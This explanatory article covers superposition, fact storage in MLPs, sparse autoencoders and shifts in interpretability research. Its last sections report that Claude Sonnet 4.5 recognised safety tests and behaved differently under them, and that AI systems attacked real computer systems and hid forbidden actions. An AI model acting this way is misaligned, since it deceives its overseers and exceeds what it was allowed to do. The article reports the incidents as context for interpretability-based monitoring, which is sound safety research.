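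I would also be careful with Guha's estimate that Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 4,096 dimensions, has room for about 40 million directions. Guha sets the model's tolerance at the mean cosine plus two standard deviations, or 0.0645, even though the formula calls for the *largest* cosine in a set. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.031 on the same measure, which is better than the trained vectors, so the comparison doesn't support Guha's conclusion that training packs vectors much more efficiently than chance. The capacity also depends so strongly on the tolerance that Guha considers the absolute numbers unreliable. Guha also notes that a geometric limit doesn't show how many directions a model has learned to use.

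### Does superposition explain why larger models are better?

Sanderson and Sun write that a space with ten times as many dimensions can hold far more than ten times as many separate ideas, and that this could be why larger models perform so much better. The number of nearly perpendicular directions does grow that quickly, but the number of facts a model can store grows much more slowly.

A model has to store each fact in its weights, whereas directions exist even if the model doesn't use them. Recording which of $F$ possible answers belongs to each of $F$ questions takes about $\log_2 F$ bits per fact, and each parameter can hold only a limited number of bits. The number of parameters therefore has to grow at least in proportion to $F\log F$, so the number of stored facts can't grow exponentially with the number of parameters, however the directions are arranged. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues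 report in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that several studies have found that trained language models store facts at about the $F\log F$ rate.

One-layer models that researchers trained in 2026 to memorize random facts show the same thing. The number of facts they could learn grew as the width to the power of 1.97, so a model ten times as wide could learn about 93 times as many. It also had about 100 times as many parameters, so the number of facts per parameter hardly changed.

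Nearly perpendicular directions still matter for how an MLP can reach this rate. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues found a way to write facts into an MLP without training it. Their MLP multiplies the input by two random matrices and then multiplies the two results entry by entry, which gives each input its own pattern of neuron values. The output matrix is a sum with one term per fact. For example, one term links the pattern for "France" to the vector for "Paris". Given "France", the MLP returns a mixture of all the stored answers, each weighted by how similar its input's pattern is to the pattern for "France". "Paris" gets a large weight, while the other answers get small weights and add interference.

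This construction needs a number of parameters proportional to $F\log F$, as trained MLPs do, but is 6 to 10 times less efficient than they are. Dugan and colleagues found that when answer vectors are packed more tightly, as happens when more directions share a space, an MLP needs more parameters to store the same number of facts. They found this in trained MLPs too.

In the one-layer models from 2026, trained weights stored 9.7 times as many facts as the best hand-written weights when 90% of the answers had to be correct. So researchers can now match the rate at which capacity grows, but trained networks still use a considerably better storage method than any that people have written down for these models.

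The second part of Sanderson's suggestion, that superposition helps explain scaling, has better support, though for a different reason from the one he gives. Liu and colleagues took the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it features that occur with different frequencies, and varied how strongly it used superposition. With little superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and how fast its error fell as it got wider depended on how common the ignored features were. With strong superposition, it represented all the features, and the error came mainly from interference. Over a wide range of frequencies, this error was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. It was also roughly proportional to the number of active features, as expected from the square of the typical error above, $k/d$.

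They then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared cosines between the vectors these models use to predict tokens fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. The part of the prediction error that depends on model size was inversely proportional to width to the power of 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1. At that rate, making a model ten times as wide divides this part of the error by about eight, which is far slower than an exponential improvement.

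The agreement is encouraging but doesn't establish the cause. Liu and colleagues treat tokens as the features. Wider models are also usually deeper, so some of the improvement must come from the additional layers. They argue that depth's contribution should shrink at a similar rate in well-proportioned models, but they did not measure it separately. They also expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers instead of width.

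## The video as an introduction to interpretability research

In April 2024, four months before chapter 7 came out, Sanderson's channel had over 6 million subscribers. Willison (2024) gave that figure in a link blog for programmers and called the preceding chapter, on attention, by far the clearest explanation of the subject anywhere. There is little on the public record about chapter 7 itself. Class Central's course catalogue includes it and mentions its links to alignment and interpretability research, but that doesn't show that any teacher has assigned it. *Mechanistic Interpretability and How LLMs Understand*, an online video about the field, lists the 3Blue1Brown series among its references, along with *Toy Models of Superposition* and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of language models.

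The video's ideas also appear in learners' notes, sometimes with mistakes. *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*, a page of study notes, contains a Python program that starts with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and penalizes them for not being perpendicular. Sanderson used the same numbers in the demonstration he had to correct.

A blog post called *I want to give you headache* repeats Sanderson's sentence about the lemma almost word for word, then concludes that a model with 768 dimensions can store 662,000 ideas. This number equals $e^{0.01745 \times 768}$, and 0.01745 is the cosine of 89 degrees, so the blogger seems to have used the video's tolerance of one degree and left out the square on $\varepsilon$. The Welch bound allows at most 1,002 vectors for that tolerance. The blogger then asks why anyone needed hundreds of billions of parameters if a small model has so much room. They are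 needed because each stored fact also takes up space in the weights.

### The researchers' response

*Fact Finding* now has a greeting for people who follow the link to it: "If you've come here via 3Blue1Brown, hi!" Below it, Nanda and colleagues list Nanda's guide to getting started, a reading list of papers, a long interview about the field, coding tutorials from the training programme ARENA, and an interactive demonstration on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The researchers evidently expected some viewers to want to do this work themselves, though how many did is unknown.

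Nanda later assessed the study for the forum's review of posts from 2023. He still thought the idea had been worth trying, but he called the results "fairly negative" and said the project had taken longer than it should have. He admitted he was biased, but he trusted its analysis of factual recall more than most others and thought some of its techniques were widely useful. As far as he could see, few researchers had built on the study. He added, "Though, this did get discussed in a 3Blue1Brown video ..."

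Later work on fact storage has mostly built MLPs that store facts instead of reverse-engineering trained ones. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) cites Nanda's study among the reverse-engineering attempts, then presents a way to construct such MLPs, as Garcia and colleagues did. Researchers who build the weights know how they work, so they avoid the problem that the Google DeepMind team could not solve.

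### Yoder's article and the debate about it

Nick Yoder's corrections to the video's demonstration grew into an article, *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*, after Sanderson invited Yoder to share the findings with the channel's audience. In September 2025, the user lawrenceyan posted the article on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it received 286 points and 94 comments within about 11 hours.

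The most detailed criticism came from the user cgadski, who noted that Yoder was working on spherical codes without citing any research on them. A spherical code is a set of points on a sphere with a minimum angle between any two, and mathematicians have long studied how large such sets can be. Yoder instead estimated a constant from experiments and extrapolated. According to cgadski, the graph behind the constant did not make clear whether the crucial value came from 30,000 vectors in two dimensions or two vectors in 30,000 dimensions. Neither would justify an estimate for $10^{200}$ vectors in about 12,000 dimensions.

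This is a serious problem for the article's formula but not for the general claim, which cgadski accepted and explained using information theory. Suppose someone sends a message as $d$ numbers over a noisy line. Each number carries a certain amount of information despite the noise, so the total grows in proportion to $d$, and the number of messages the receiver can tell apart grows exponentially. Nearly perpendicular vectors are one way to encode such messages.

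Other commenters doubted that we can learn much about language models from this kind of counting. Yoder had concluded that 1,000 to 20,000 dimensions provide "more than adequate capacity for representing human knowledge and reasoning". The user yorwba called that far too optimistic, because the difficult part is keeping related concepts in the right order of similarity. If compression can change each cosine by up to 0.087, the tolerance at 85 degrees, two concepts with cosines of 0.50 and 0.55 to a third can easily swap places. The same error would hardly matter between two unrelated concepts.

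Another commenter, gpjanik, went further and denied that models need to keep concepts perpendicular at all, arguing that a model's understanding comes from the whole computation rather than the geometry of its embeddings. Replying to yorwba, sigmoid10 defended near-perpendicularity, arguing that a model's outputs depend on cosines, so training favors moving unrelated representations apart. A third user, dwohnitmok, pointed out that the same geometric intuitions underlie much of the research on sparse autoencoders. gpjanik had also cited sparse autoencoders, but as evidence that concepts have no clear separate places.

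The evidence doesn't fully support either side. Guha found that token vectors are nearly perpendicular in some models and far from it in others. The millions of features found in one Anthropic model can't all be exactly perpendicular, because the model has far fewer dimensions than features. Guha concludes that they must be nearly perpendicular, but some could still point in similar directions.

niemandhier, commenting on the same article, objected that the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma preserves distances between a finite number of points and guarantees nothing about the shape of a continuous surface through them. That is correct, but the commenter's suggestion that this explains some of the failures of language models was a guess.

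Commenters also criticized the research itself. One said that the word "superposition" encourages people who believe language models are quantum systems. Another, adroniser, criticized Anthropic's posts for discussing features at length without concretely defining what a feature is. Without a definition, it is hard to say whether a method has found a model's real features or just a convenient set of its own.

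### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Sanderson tells curious viewers to look up, after the model itself is finished. Its input $\vec{x}$ is a vector for one token, taken from between two layers or from the neurons of one MLP. The autoencoder turns this vector into a much longer list of feature values, $\vec{f}$, and then tries to rebuild the original from the list:

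$$\vec{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e\vec{x} + \vec{b}_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\vec{f} + \vec{b}_d.$$

These are the same steps as in an MLP, but the target is different. An MLP has to produce something useful for the next layer, whereas the autoencoder only has to reproduce its own input. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and training adjusts all the weights to minimize

$$L = |\vec{x} - \hat{x}|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

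The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each input from only a few of them. Without the second term, the autoencoder could use its wide middle layer to copy the input in a way researchers couldn't learn anything from. In this version the columns of $W_d$ have a fixed length of one, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the columns longer and the feature values smaller.

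A case with three features in two dimensions can be checked by hand. Suppose the features' directions are 120 degrees apart and both matrices use these directions, with no biases. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the autoencoder finds the right features but at half their strength. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, the directions can be much closer to perpendicular, but the method still depends on few features being active at once.

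As a side effect, the sparsity term always makes the measured strength of a feature a little too low. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter lists of active features but worse reconstructions, and no value of $\lambda$ is inherently correct.

Researchers mostly want the feature values and directions rather than the reconstruction. The features have no labels, so a person or another language model has to look at the passages that activate a feature and work out what they have in common. One such study from 2023, which Guha summarizes, found features for parts of names, especially last names, and for legal terms and references to court cases.

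### From thousands of features to millions

The idea behind the method is older than language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a formal version of a post that Anthropic published in 2024, relates superposition to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a signal from fewer measurements than seem necessary. Recovery is possible if the signal is sparse, and a sparse autoencoder likewise assumes that features are sparse.

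In October 2023, in its first major result with sparse autoencoders, Anthropic broke a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features. Seven months later, it applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, using autoencoders with up to about 34 million features. One of these features represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it changed the model's behavior in a predictable way. This shows that the model uses the feature's direction, which a list of passages that activate the feature can't establish.

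A team led by Max Tegmark at MIT also studied how the features are arranged in space. According to IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, features for math and for code form separate regions, and smaller "crystals" encode relationships between words, much like Sanderson's arrow from "man" to "woman".

Features only partly answer the question in the video's title, though. In a comment on the post by Nanda and colleagues, a user called LawrenceC expected a wide enough autoencoder to find a feature for Michael Jordan, but doubted that the method would help with memorized one-off strings that have no internal structure. Even a clean Michael Jordan feature wouldn't explain how the MLPs get from the name to the sport. In his review, Nanda suggested using transcoders instead, which are networks that learn to reproduce an MLP's output, like the one researchers trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

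Superposition also causes trouble there. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even a perfect set of features would not make a model's weights readable. Features in different layers interact through a space with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so some pairs have a strong connection only because their directions overlap. If the two features are never active together, the connection does nothing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these connections went unused over millions of tokens. To study the problem more simply, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps.

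### What researchers now expect from interpretability

When they published *Fact Finding*, Nanda and his colleagues saw the success of sparse autoencoders as strong evidence that superposition is the norm, and they recommended the method for studying how models represent facts. The team then spent most of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, while the team was trying to improve scores for how well autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity. The team learned more after it started testing what the method was good for.

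Autoencoders were "actually pretty great" for coming up with explanations that nobody had expected, but simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. One such tool is the linear probe, a readout trained on labelled examples, like the one that found athletes' sports in Pythia. Another is the steering vector, the difference between a model's activity on two kinds of prompt.

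Nanda's favourite example of useful interpretability relies on such a vector. In Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to show no misaligned behavior, but it had recognized that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activity on prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, and the researchers could go back to testing it. The arithmetic is the same as "woman" minus "man" in Sanderson's refresher on directions, and researchers can do it without knowing how the model stores anything.

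*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made the change official for the Google DeepMind team. The team replaced ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim with work on problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI, using experiments to measure progress. Nanda still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, but wants his team to stop after about two weeks and find an objective task that shows whether it has learned anything useful.

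Sparse autoencoders remain in use. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called them "a valuable tool" and described a new variant. The company has also developed methods that don't require a dictionary of features. One, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes at an intermediate layer affect later results, averages this over many positions in text, and uses the average to translate the layer's activity into words. Some positions add a lot of noise to that average. The October issue describes an improved version that sorts the activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. This version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

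Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of direction on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

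Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the models than with any particular failed experiment. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch bad behavior by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already bases some monitoring of its deployed models on tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
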